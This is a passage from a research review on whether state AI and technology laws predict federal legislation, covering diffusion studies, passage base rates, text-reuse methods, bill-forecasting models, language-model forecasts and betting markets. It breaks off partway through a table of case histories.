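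Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators fear seeming indifferent to jobs in hard times, but there are more ordinary explanations. Their inflation variable is the national annual rate, so it has only six values for 2017 to 2022. Nobody can separate its effect from that of everything else that changed nationally in those years. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. The model also uses about fifteen variables to explain at most 27 enactments, while a common rule of thumb is to have ten events per variable.

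The study's second analysis uses more data, over 1,700 votes by individual legislators in 32 roll calls, mainly on final passage. Democrats had a 99.8% chance of voting for an AI bill that protects consumers, and Republicans had an 84% chance. Even the Republican figure is high because leaders rarely hold a final vote on a bill that will lose. The parties did not clearly differ on other AI bills, many of them about economic development. By 2022, AI votes were splitting the parties more than the average vote did.

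Later work supports the idea that bipartisan support for AI laws fades over time. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed the debates over four AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that support was broad in both parties at first but narrowed as lobbying became better organised and AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. About 2% of the invited legislators responded, and all four bills passed, so the study can't show how often bills with early bipartisan support become law. Jacobson and colleagues also report that Parinandi and colleagues found no effect of one-party government, but the original study reports a weak positive effect.

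Party matters less where states only give advice. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found no significant partisan pattern in how state guidance for schools treats equity and responsible use. It also found little link between a state's resources and its priorities.

### The Brookings studies

A team writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published three analyses of state AI bills. The first, *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), counted 260 measures, of which 22 had passed by 27 June 2025. The next two use qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. It can show, for example, that states with young populations and Democratic-leaning voters tend to introduce many AI bills. The method doesn't give a probability for any bill, so nobody can compute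 a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examines which states introduce AI bills and describes two barriers. Some states lack the money and expertise to legislate on AI, and others have both but object to regulation on principle. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington face neither barrier.

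*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, March 2026) examined which of 386 bills had passed by 20 October 2025. Its clearest result is that passage rates varied by subject. Of 114 bills on "responsible governance", such as rules for the government's own use of AI, 44 (38.6%) had passed, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust and a still lower share of bills that protect individuals. Rules that bind only the state government are easy to pass, but they give companies no reason to go to Congress, so the easiest state laws to enact may be among the least likely to create pressure for a federal one.

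The results about states are harder to use. So few bills had passed or failed that Denford and colleagues analysed "not passed" and "not failed" instead. Both groups include every pending bill, and 80% of the transparency bills were pending. For instance, a workforce with little technical education appears as a path to both outcomes, which together mean that bills in those states tend to stay in committee. The explanations are mostly conjecture, as the team often acknowledges. For example, they speculate that rich Democratic states stall bills because their technology companies oppose them.

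### Do AI committees make laws more likely?

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) counted 31 states that had set up a committee or task force to study AI, 18 of which had published a report. Dawson and colleagues counted 34 states with such a body. Migineishvili and colleagues write that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws, a finding they credit to Parinandi and colleagues.

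Parinandi and colleagues found that legislators who sat on the committee responsible for a consumer-protection AI bill were more likely to vote for it. This result concerns individual members of ordinary legislative committees, and no variable in the state-level models records whether a state had set up a body to study AI. A study committee may still be a useful early sign of regulation, but this evidence doesn't show it. States that were already inclined to regulate may also be the ones that create study committees. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees' reports stress the benefits of AI more than its risks, which makes them seem less like a step toward regulation.

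### How many AI bills pass?

Any model that predicts whether bills will pass has to beat the base rate, which varies by source. Other sources for that rate are a Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) count of bills from 2019 to 2024 and MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* and *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*.

| Source | Bills covered | Introduced | Passed | Share |
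|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | AI, 2018–2022 | 181 | 27 | 15% |
| VCU | AI, 2019–2024 | nearly 900 | 142 | about 16% |
| Dawson and colleagues | AI, 2025 to 27 June | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| MultiState | AI, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| MultiState | Deepfakes only, 2025 | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| Denford and colleagues | Governance only, to 20 October 2025 | 114 | 44 | 39% |

Timing explains only part of the gaps. Brookings reported that bills against nonconsensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material were the most common kind in mid-2025 and that none had become law. MultiState counted 68 deepfake laws that year, most of them about sexual images, and Ballotpedia's count suggests that most had passed by about mid-year. The Brookings list must have missed a large part of the most successful category of AI legislation, so its passage rates and conclusions about states deserve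 caution.

Even a good predictor of whether a bill passes may improve a forecast only slightly. Using MultiState's figures, a forecast of 12% for every 2025 bill has a Brier score of 0.105. Forecasting 23% for deepfake bills and 8% for the rest improves the score only to 0.101, although deepfake bills passed at nearly three times the rate of the others. The improvement is this small even with rates taken from the same bills being forecast.

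### Why none of this is yet a forecast of Congress

DellaVigna and Kim, Parinandi and colleagues, and the Brookings team all fitted models to past laws and described the fit, but none reports a test on laws left out of the fitting. DellaVigna and Kim mention prediction as one use of their estimates, and they give a pseudo-R² of 0.19 for the 2010s, which measures how much better the model fits its own data than a constant would. A simple test would be to estimate the coefficients on data up to 2010, use them unchanged to forecast adoptions from 2011 to 2020, and compare the Brier score with that of the base rate. Denford and colleagues plan to repeat their analysis on the 2026 sessions, but refitting a model to new bills is easier than predicting them.

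Sexual deepfake laws show how a forecast based on the average law can go wrong. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) lists California, Texas and Virginia as the first states to regulate deepfakes, all in 2019. Democrats controlled California's government, Republicans controlled Texas's, and control was divided in Virginia. By January 2026, Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes. A forecaster who assumed that a technology rule of the 2010s would follow party lines would have been badly wrong. The mix of parties among the first three adopters was only a hint of this, because Texas's law was about elections, not sexual images.

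DellaVigna and Kim stress that the coefficients also don't show why states act alike. If one lobbyist took the same bill to five neighbouring capitals, the forecast for a sixth state might be accurate, but it would fail once the lobbyist stopped promoting the bill in the region.

The equations leave out Congress. Each row of data is a state that could adopt a policy in a given year, and the main terms describe what similar states have done. Congress has no group of similar governments to follow. SPID lists the year each state adopted a policy but not whether Congress later did the same, so a researcher would have to add that by hand, including for all the policies that Congress ignored. The researcher would also have to check whether each policy started in the states or in Washington. The 602 policies include the Medicaid expansion and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the welfare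 programme that Congress created in 1996. A careless coder could record both as state ideas that became national law, although Washington designed them and the states signed up.

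## Statistical studies of how state laws reach Congress

Few diffusion researchers have included a higher level of government in their models. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, reviewed 25 years of diffusion articles in a leading state politics journal and found that most of the literature still looks at how one state influences another. The study of upward spread with the best data on enacted laws covers cities and states, while studies of Congress mostly measure outcomes short of enactment.

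### Antismoking laws, from cities to states

In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden followed three kinds of antismoking law from 1975 to 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, on smoking in restaurants, and on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. Using 2,256 observations, they fitted the type of hazard model that Berry and Berry had applied to lotteries. They added a variable for the share of a state's residents who lived in cities that already had the law, counting only cities of 50,000 people or more.

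On average, this share had no detectable effect (coefficient −0.68, standard error 0.96), but other states and Congress clearly did affect adoption. For a state with four neighbours, each neighbour that passed a law raised the yearly odds of adoption by 59%. The odds that a state would restrict out-of-pack sales tripled after 1992, when Congress threatened to withhold grants from states that failed to stop sales to minors.

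The average concealed two opposite effects. When Shipan and Volden let the effect of city laws vary with the professionalism of the state legislature, they got this result:

effect of local coverage on the log-odds of a state law = −4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

The effect is negative below a score of 0.32 and positive above it. The pressure valve outweighed the snowball in just over half the states, the two nearly balanced in about a third, and the snowball won in the rest. Legislators' salaries, a simpler measure of professionalism, gave the same pattern. For restaurants, the model's yearly chances of a state law were:

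| Legislators' salary | No residents covered by city laws | Half of residents covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

The formula can't be reliably applied to Congress. The professionalism index compares each legislature with Congress, so Congress itself would score 1, but no state came close to that score, and a straight line fitted to state legislatures can't be trusted that far out. At a score of 1, the formula gives an effect of 9.49, which means that a rule covering half the population would multiply the odds of a federal law by about 115.

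The result on advocates is more useful for forecasting Congress. Shipan and Volden measured advocates' strength using a survey that ranked the most effective lobbies in each state. Where no health group made the top 20, each extra 1% of residents covered by city laws cut the odds of a state law by over 3%. Where health groups made the top ten, each extra 1% raised the odds by just over 2%. This is the best statistical evidence for Indicator 5, the state champion, but it is fairly weak. The pooled result is significant only at the 10% level, and when Shipan and Volden analysed each kind of law separately, it held only for laws on out-of-pack sales.

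They suggest that the focus on children in that debate left opponents without a respectable argument, so strong advocates could build on city laws without much resistance. If so, a champion matters most when the harm is also narrow (Indicator 6). But they also suggest that the result could come from measurement error. The survey dates from 1994, about when most states were passing youth-access laws, so it may measure advocates' strength more accurately for those laws than for the others.

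### What share of state policies did Washington take up?

Two older studies examined federal adoption directly. One is Keith Boeckelman's *The Influence of States on Federal Policy Adoptions* (1992). *State Policy and National Representation* (Trachtman 2022) groups it with later research on Medicaid and health policy that found state policies had little influence on national decisions.

Stacey Hunter Hecht's dissertation, *Laboratories or Lighthouses* (2001), had a far more encouraging result. It found that the national government later took up nearly 60% of the states' welfare experiments from 1978 to 1996, according to *Policy Attention in State and Nation* (Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner 2008). These experiments included work requirements and rules that tied benefits to school attendance.

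Using 60% as a base rate for state technology laws would produce very poor forecasts. Welfare was already a joint federal-state programme with federal money and rules, and states needed federal permission for many of their experiments. Congress could therefore amend an existing statute and draw on officials who already knew the results, which is about as strong a federal carrier (Indicator 7) as a state policy can have.

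The successes were also linked, because the 1996 welfare act took up many experiments at once. Dozens of separate forecasts made in 1995 would have been right or wrong together, depending on whether a welfare bill passed. The act also left some of these ideas to the states' discretion, and those would not count as scaling up here because they weren't binding.

### Do state bills lead to hearings or bills in Congress?

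Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner studied an earlier stage, reasoning that Congress has to notice a problem before it can copy a solution. They counted state bills from 1995 to 1999 in 12 policy areas, from agriculture to welfare, and matched them with congressional hearings up to 2000. They then tested whether the yearly percentage change in hearings was related to the percentage change in state bills in the same year and in the year before. A rise in hearings a year after a rise in state bills would suggest that states stimulate Congress, and a fall would suggest that state action substitutes for federal action.

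They found neither. Weighting the bills by the size of each state's economy made no difference.

The study was too small to rule out much, however, with 36 observations in the full model and up to 48 in the simpler versions. It estimated that 10% more state bills in one year went with 6% more hearings in the next, but given the large standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 10% fall to a 22% rise. When Lowery and colleagues dropped the same-year variable, the estimate changed sign. Some of the counts were also tiny. Insurance had one to four hearings a year, so a single extra hearing could double the figure. In the study's favour, the same team had used similar data to show that congressional hearings affected state bills.

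Alex Garlick's *Laboratories of Politics* (2023) concludes instead that attention to policies does spread from the states to Congress. A preprint on the data, *Measuring and Analyzing the Policy Agendas of American State Legislatures* (2020), covers 22 policy areas and reports that the number of bills in Congress on a subject is associated with the number of state bills on it in the previous session. Garlick counted state bills from 1991 to 2018 using keyword searches of the LexisNexis database and checked the results against states that sort their own bills by topic. Lowery and colleagues also searched LexisNexis, so the disagreement probably has little to do with how the researchers found state bills.

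Any member can introduce a bill with little effort, but committee chairs decide which hearings to hold, and committees have limited time for them. A representative who copies a law from their home state therefore raises the number of bills but not the number of hearings.

Garlick also had far more data, about 300 combinations of area and Congress, from 22 areas over 14 Congresses. The period covers several changes of party control, whereas Lowery and colleagues studied only years with a Democratic president and a Republican Congress. Garlick used a longer lag too, comparing Congress with the previous legislative session and not just the previous year. A state law passed in the spring of one year may well inspire a federal bill two winters later, when a new Congress begins.

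Both findings could therefore be right. State activity may influence which bills members write without affecting how committees spend their time. Neither study can identify a particular rule, because a count of health bills does not distinguish a bill to ban something from a bill to permit it.

Researchers could now run a better test. In *Measuring the Policy Content of Congressional and American State Legislation*, Dee and Garlick (2025) trained a machine-learning model to sort 1.687 million bills and resolutions, from Congress and all 50 states since about 2009, into a single list of topics. The model's labels match those of human coders on about 90% of congressional bills, which is roughly the rate of agreement the coders aim for among themselves. But the list has only one topic for technology, so a rise in state bills about AI would be hard to tell from a rise in bills about broadband.

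### Do state laws change how members of Congress act?

Karch and Rosenthal (2016), in *Vertical Diffusion and the Shifting Politics of Electronic Commerce*, followed one issue through several stages of lawmaking. States wanted to collect sales tax on online purchases, and their allies passed increasingly aggressive state laws to press Congress to act. These laws influenced the options members of Congress considered, the arguments they made and, less consistently, which bills they cosponsored, but the influence faded in the later stages. If that pattern is general, a federal bill modelled on a state law is weak evidence that the law will become national, because Congress copies state laws at the stage when states have the most influence and enactment is furthest away.

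Trachtman's marijuana study has the strongest design of any study on Congress. Members from states that had legalised marijuana were more likely to support marijuana bills in the 2019–2021 Congress, but this proves little about the effect of legalisation, because voters who favour legalisation probably also elect members who favour it. Trachtman needed a factor that made some states more likely to legalise but was otherwise unrelated to how their members behaved.

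The answer was the citizen initiative, a procedure in 24 states that lets voters pass laws directly. Most of these states introduced it around 1900, long before marijuana was an issue. The first eight states to legalise marijuana for general adult use all did so by initiative. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of legalisation = (difference in members' support between initiative states and other states) / (difference in legalisation between the same two groups)

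Trachtman scored legalisation as 0 for none, 1 for medical use and 2 for adult use. As an invented example, if initiative states were 0.6 steps ahead on this scale and their members of Congress were 12 percentage points more likely to sponsor a bill, the effect would be 12 / 0.6, or 20 percentage points per step.

| Measure in Congress | What it would do | Effect of one step on sponsorship | Effect of one step on House and Senate votes |
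|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Banking Act | Protect banks that serve legal marijuana businesses | +20 points | None detected |
| STATES Act | Exempt people who follow their state's marijuana law from federal enforcement | About the same | No vote held |
| MORE Act | End the federal prohibition | None detected | None detected |
| Budget amendments, 2019 and 2020 | Stop federal prosecutions where marijuana is legal | Not measured | +7 and +9 points |

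The House held all of these votes, and the Senate voted on none of the three bills.

The method fails if initiative states differ in some other way that affects Congress. To check for this, Trachtman looked at bills from the 1980s that would have let doctors prescribe marijuana. Members from initiative states were no more likely to sponsor these bills, which suggests that the later difference came from legalisation. Excluding the western states, where initiatives are most common, gave similar but less precise results.

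Trachtman credits the effect mainly to the new industry. Its spending on federal lobbying grew from $45,000 in 2012 to nearly $6 million in 2019, and in the 2018 elections it gave money in 19% of House races in adult-use states and 2% elsewhere. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado, opposed his state's legalisation in 2012, but six years later he was threatening to block judicial nominees until the federal government promised to leave the industry alone. Public support for legalisation grew no faster in states that had legalised than in comparable states that had not, so a change in voters' views probably doesn't explain the effect.

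The marijuana industry wanted protection where it already operated. State legalisation made members of Congress more likely to sponsor the banking and enforcement bills but had no detectable effect on sponsorship of the MORE Act, the bill closest to a national version of the state laws. The banking bill would not have counted as scaling up, as defined here, even if Congress had passed it, because it doesn't legalise marijuana.

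*Laboratories of Power*, Trachtman's 2021 dissertation, compares marijuana companies with rooftop solar installers. Solar installers that had grown in states with favourable laws lobbied other states, while marijuana companies concentrated on Congress because a federal ban was hurting their business. State laws seem to influence Congress in this way only when they create an industry that federal law obstructs. Most state AI rules impose duties on existing companies, so they are unlikely to create such a lobby.

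Voters can also influence Congress through ballot measures. Trachtman cites work by Huder, Ragusa and Smith (2011) on measures about campaign finance, the minimum wage and same-sex marriage. The outcomes of these measures influenced how House members voted but had no similar effect in the Senate, where contested bills need 60 votes.

### From attention and support to enactment

Of this research on Congress, only Boeckelman's and Hecht's work concerns federal adoption. The rest measures hearings, bill introductions, arguments, sponsorship or votes. These measures can help a forecaster with timing, since a rule that no member has put into a bill is unlikely to become law within the year. They are much less useful for predicting which bills will pass.

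Suppose state activity raises the chance that someone introduces a matching federal bill from 50% to 90%, and that 2% of such bills become law. The chance of a federal law rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. A forecaster who stayed at 1.0% would worsen their expected Brier score by only 0.008², or 0.00006. In practice, accounting for this effect often doesn't improve the forecast at all, because a federal bill usually exists by the time many states have a rule. For example, members of Congress have introduced bans on election deepfakes more than once, so further state laws can't make an introduction much more likely.

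Support is a better sign than attention that a state policy will become national law, but it matters only if someone schedules a vote. The House passed the SAFE Banking Act, a marijuana banking bill, by 321 votes to 103 in September 2019, but it died in the Senate. By 2024, 38 states had legalised marijuana for medical or adult use, according to the Marijuana Policy Project's *MPP Scorecard U.S. Congress and Incumbents 2024* (2024), and possessing even one joint was still a federal crime. A forecast based only on the number of states, the industry's lobbying and the House vote would have been too confident.

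A direct test would list state policies, record which ones Congress later enacted, and estimate how much each indicator raised the chance of enactment. Such a test needs many successes. If Congress enacted 3% of state policies, the illustrative rate used earlier, the 700 or so policies in the SPID database would include about 21 successes. Under the rule of thumb of ten successes per indicator, that is enough to estimate the effects of two indicators. Testing all eight would take 80 successes, or about 2,700 state policies at the same rate, nearly four times as many as SPID contains.

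## Forecasts from bill text, machine learning and betting markets

Researchers' hand-compiled lists of policies are too short to test all eight indicators, but legislatures now publish the text of nearly every bill. Software can search those texts for shared wording, and models trained on past bills can estimate which new ones will pass. Traders also bet on what Congress will do. These tools apply to a particular bill or deadline, whereas diffusion models describe how policies spread over years.

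### Matching passages in two bills

Text reuse is wording that appears in more than one document. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, looked for it in about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Their method has three steps:

1. A search tool finds the 500 bills whose language is closest to that of a given bill, because comparing every possible pair would take too much computing.
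2. For each pair, an algorithm from molecular biology, where it matches genetic sequences, finds the best-matching passage. It adds points for each word that matches and subtracts points for words that differ or are missing.
3. A correction lowers the score of any passage that resembles a random sample of 1,000 other matches, because wording that turns up everywhere is probably legal boilerplate.

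One of their examples pairs an Alaska bill with a North Carolina bill. Both contain "is amended by adding" and, a few words later, "compact for a balanced budget". In the full passage, 13 words match, two differ and one is missing from the Alaska bill. If each matching word earns 2 points and each different or missing word loses 1 point, the full passage scores 26 − 3 = 23. The five-word phrase at the end scores only 10 by itself, so the algorithm returns the longer passage.

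Most pairs of bills share little wording. Of 225 million pairs, about 43,000 scored above 1,000, and the median score was 18. Linder and colleagues checked the method against the National Conference of State Legislatures' lists of bills grouped by subject. Pairs that scored well above 100 were nearly always on the same list, but most pairs on the same list scored lower. High scores therefore identify copies reliably, but two bills with a low score may still be similar in substance. Counting states by shared wording would probably understate breadth (Indicator 1). It could also distort the party balance (Indicator 2), because Republican legislators' bills resemble each other across states more than Democratic legislators' do.

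### Who wrote the shared wording?

Linder and colleagues also found that states that earlier research had linked by diffusion shared more text, with an expected score 46% higher. Shared text doesn't show that one state copied another, though, because both may have copied a third party.

Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, compared state laws on insurance coverage of abortion and on the use of force in self-defence with bills that interest groups had written for any state to adopt. On each subject, an interest group was the most central source of wording. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 0.948 out of 1 for similarity to a bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group.

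Stramp (2014), in *Understanding State Lawmaking*, picked a widely shared provision at random and traced it to a less partisan source, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states. The provision, on moving a legal guardianship from one state to another, appeared in bills in 17 states.

Both kinds of source can help a forecaster. An interest group that has placed its bill in many states may later campaign for it in Washington (Indicator 5). The Uniform Law Commission aims to make state laws alike, so its success may remove a reason for Congress to act.

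### Rules that become law inside other bills

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, applied the same algorithm to all 11,081 bills of the 2009–2010 Congress, section by section. In a test against human judgments, it caught 97% of the shared policy ideas, but about a third of its matches were false alarms. Most of these were boilerplate, so the researchers added further filters.

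They then traced the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The bill that became the act, H.R. 3590, began as a six-page proposal on mortgage subsidies for military personnel, but the Senate replaced its whole text. Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, and only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, although no Republican voted for the act.

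Two of the earlier bills, for example, would have required employers to give nursing mothers break time and a private place to express milk. Neither passed, but the requirement became law as a section of the act. A researcher who counted only enacted bills would record both as failures.

Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call bills that pass inside other bills "hitchhikers", and find that more Senate bills become law as hitchhikers on House bills than on their own. In LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, the same researchers estimate that about half of the bills that become law are hitchhikers. They counted only whole bills inserted into another bill from the same Congress, so the true share of ideas that become law this way is probably higher.

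Counting bills that pass inside other bills raises the base rate. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 of them, or 3%, pass under their own number. If another 300 pass inside other bills, the rate is 6%. Forecasters should therefore ask whether any federal law will contain the rule by a given date, and researchers who score past forecasts should also search the text of large laws.

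Hitchhikers also support the idea that a rule needs a federal carrier (Indicator 7), but they don't show how well the indicator predicts. Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so nearly every proposal has a possible carrier. A forecaster needs to know which proposals the committee leaders will let into the bill.

### Predicting enactment on the day of introduction

Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, forecast which of 68,863 bills in Congress from 2001 to 2015 would become law; fewer than 4% did. For each two-year Congress, Nay trained the models only on earlier Congresses and then forecast every bill in the new one, a kind of test that the diffusion studies lack.

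The text model compares each sentence of a bill with the language of past bills that passed and those that failed. The context model uses facts such as the sponsor's party, seniority and committee role, the number of cosponsors and the bill's subject. The baseline forecast is the share of earlier bills from the same chamber that became law. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Inputs | On introduction | With the latest version of the bill |
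|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

On the day of introduction, the text alone does no better than the baseline by this measure. A model that uses both text and context cuts the score by 17% relative to the baseline. It also ranks bills well, giving a randomly chosen enacted bill a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time.

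With the latest data the improvement rises to 40%, but much of that comes from hindsight. The latest text of an enacted bill dates from late in its passage, and 87% of bills never change after introduction because they never advance. A revised text is therefore a sign that a bill has advanced. The 17% figure is fairer for a forecast made months ahead. Nay also counts a bill as a success only if that same bill became law, so the two bills on nursing mothers would count as failures.

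### What committee action adds

In *How Predictable is Your State?*, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018) studied an earlier step, whether a bill reaches the floor of its chamber. They used over a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, D.C. On average, 41% of bills reach the floor, but the share ranges from under 15% in New Jersey to 75% in Colorado, so they built separate models for each chamber.

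Guessing the more common outcome in each chamber is right 68% of the time. Using the bill's title and short description raises accuracy to 73%, and adding its sponsors and committee raises it to 86%. An observer can see all of this information at or soon after introduction. Adding later events, such as amendments and committee votes, raises accuracy to 94%.

The test was easier than Nay's. Eidelman and colleagues split the bills into ten groups and tested on each in turn, so the training data could include later sessions than the ones being tested. The later events also run up to the floor action, when little remains to forecast.

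Still, reaching the floor is a large step toward becoming law. In their data on Congress, about 13% of bills reached the floor, while in Nay's data fewer than 4% became law. A bill that reaches the floor therefore has roughly a one-in-four chance of becoming law, about seven times that of an average bill at introduction.

The *Track record* (2026) page of the forecasting site 535.fyi describes how the site multiplies the results of three models. They estimate the chance that a bill gets a floor vote, the chance that it passes that vote, and the chance that it survives the other chamber and the president. With invented figures of 10%, 80% and 40%, the bill has a 3.2% chance of becoming law. Doubling the chance of getting a vote to 20% would double this to 6.4%, while raising the chance of passing the vote to 100% would increase it only to 4%.

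In tests on five Congresses not used to train its models, 535.fyi's forecasts of individual members' votes had Brier scores 66% to 76% better than the base rate, but its forecasts of enactment were only 9% to 13% better. Members' votes are easier to predict because party explains so many of them, whereas enactment depends on a few leaders who decide which bills get a vote. None of the site's live forecasts had resolved when it published these figures in June 2026.

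### Language models

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, asked large language models whether 99 AI bills from Congress and other legislatures would pass. The outcomes were already known, and 38 of the bills had passed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills forecast correctly and the share of failed bills forecast correctly.

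| Forecaster | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 |
| Language model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Simple rule that looks only at whether the bill is in Congress | 0.86 |
| Language model with the text and a list of earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight language-model agents in discussion, then a summary | 0.96 |

Hindsight may have raised the two highest scores. Of the bills, 64% predated the training of the models behind the 0.96 score, so those models may have reproduced outcomes from their training data. Many of the earlier events came from analyses that experts published after the bill's date, and an analyst who knows the outcome may pick out the events that led to it.

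The simple rule does so well because bills in Congress nearly always fail. Le and colleagues found 558 bills with AI-related titles in Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. Because the rule treats all bills alike, it can't identify which ones will pass. The scan matched only titles, so it may miss AI provisions inside larger laws.

The study's main models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far stronger, so 0.80 probably understates how well a language model can now predict from a bill's text. The cleanest test would be to record a current model's probabilities for pending bills and compare them with the outcomes. Work on Europe has focused on votes. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) uses language models to simulate legislators. Parliament votes only after the Commission has made a proposal, so such a simulation can't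 predict whether the Commission will take up a national rule.

### Betting markets

On the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so traders read a price of 10 cents as a 10% chance. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, reports that Kalshi's own researchers studied 2.3 million bets. The Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts, was 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier, which Hoffman describes as on a par with "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Bellwether's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, a Stanford project, gives the two exchanges a combined score of 0.08 on the day before an election.

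These scores are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast bills. Forecasting 2.5% for each of the 558 AI bills would have scored 0.024, far better than 0.09, and required no knowledge of the individual bills. But about 40% of Kalshi's resolved political markets ended in "yes", so forecasting 40% for all of them would score 0.24. Nobody seems to have published a Brier score for resolved questions about technology legislation alone.

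Calibration gives a forecaster more to work with. Nam Anh Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 292 million trades on the two exchanges and found that prices in political markets sit too close to 50%. Le measures this with a slope, b:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is zero, a slope of 1 means that the price equals the probability. For political contracts on Kalshi more than a month before closing, the slope was 1.73. With a set to zero, a price of 70 cents means a chance of about 81%, and a price of 10 cents means about 2%. At Polymarket's average slope for politics, 1.31, a 10-cent price means about 5%. A forecaster who sees a bill at 10 cents should therefore usually estimate its chance at less than 10%.

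How much lower is uncertain, because Le's political category combines elections with government policy. The analysis also leaves out prices below 5 cents, where most bills would belong if traders priced them near the base rate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that markets beat every poll-based model in the national presidential race, but that thinly traded markets on individual House districts were less accurate. A market on an obscure technology bill may well be thinly traded and less accurate too.

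### Do state laws make these forecasts more accurate?

| Tool | What it forecasts | How far ahead | Does it use state adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | Which state adopts a policy next | Years | Yes, to forecast other states |
| Nay's model | Whether a bill in Congress becomes law | Two years at most | No |
| Eidelman and colleagues' models | Whether a state bill reaches the floor | One session, usually a year or two | No |
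| Le and colleagues' language models | Whether an AI bill passes | Varies | Only if a listed event mentions it |
| Betting markets | Any event with a contract | Until the contract closes | If traders consider it |

Nobody seems to have tested whether data on state adoption of a policy improves forecasts of whether Congress will enact it. Nay's variables include the region a bill's sponsor represents, but nothing about the laws in force there.

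Researchers could use existing tools to test whether state adoptions improve forecasts of which federal bills become law. They could use text alignment to count the states with a matching law on the day a federal bill is introduced, add that count to Nay's model, and compare the model's forecasts for later Congresses with and without it. They would need to count bills enacted as part of other bills ("hitchhikers") as successes, and to check by hand for state laws that impose the same duty in different words.

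Researchers should also check how often bills with a counterpart in state law pass, because the average Brier score could hide a real effect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 federal bills have such a counterpart, and 6% of those pass, compared with 3% of all bills. Taking the counterparts into account would improve the average score only from 0.0291 to 0.0290. But 60 of the 1,000 bills would have passed, when only 30 would be expected from the base rate, and that difference is too large to be explained by chance.

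State adoption may be more useful over longer periods. A model of single bills predicts only whether a bill will pass before the end of its Congress, but the same rule can be reintroduced in a later one. If a rule has an independent 3% chance of becoming law in each Congress, it has a 14% chance over five Congresses. Representative Carolyn Maloney, who sponsored one of the bills on nursing mothers, had worked on the issue for several Congresses before the requirement became law. Nay's method would have treated each attempt as a separate bill with a low chance of passing.

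## US technology rules that became federal law

Models of single bills start when a member of Congress introduces the bill, so they miss the years a rule takes to get from the states to Congress. Case histories cover those years. In each of the eight cases below, a state regulated a technology, or a use of one, and a binding federal rule on the same subject followed. The list includes only successes, so it can show how state rules reach federal law but not how often they do.

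The first table covers the states. "Both parties" means that Republican-run and Democratic-run states had the rule.

| Rule | First state | Federal rule | Years between | States with the rule shortly before | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust standards | California, 1957 | 1967 | 10 | 1 | Democrats |
| Do-not-call lists | Alaska, 1996, or Florida, 1998 | 2003 | 5 to 7 | Up to 24 in 2001, about 32 in 2003 | Both parties |
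| Spam email | Nevada, 1997 | 2003 | 6 | More than 35 | Both parties |
| Genetic discrimination | Wisconsin, about 1991 | 2008 | About 17 | More than 40, for health insurers | Both parties |
| Plastic microbeads | Illinois, 2014 | 2015 | 1 | 1 in 2014, at least 8 in 2015 | Both parties by 2015 |
| Labels on genetically modified food | Connecticut, 2013 | 2016 | 3 | 3, two of them conditional | Two by Democrats, one divided |
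| Free credit freezes | California, 2001 (with fees) | 2018 | 17 | Nearly all had freezes, few had free ones | Both parties |
| Intimate images | New Jersey, 2004 (real); Virginia, 2019 (AI-made) | 2025 | 21; 6 | Nearly all (real); about 30 (AI-made) | Both parties |

The second table covers what happened in Washington.

| Rule | Industry | Main campaigners | What set the timing | Carrier | Result |
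|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust standards | Wanted one standard | Carmakers; California's members of Congress | A rewrite of federal air-pollution law | Air Quality Act | Ceiling, except for California |
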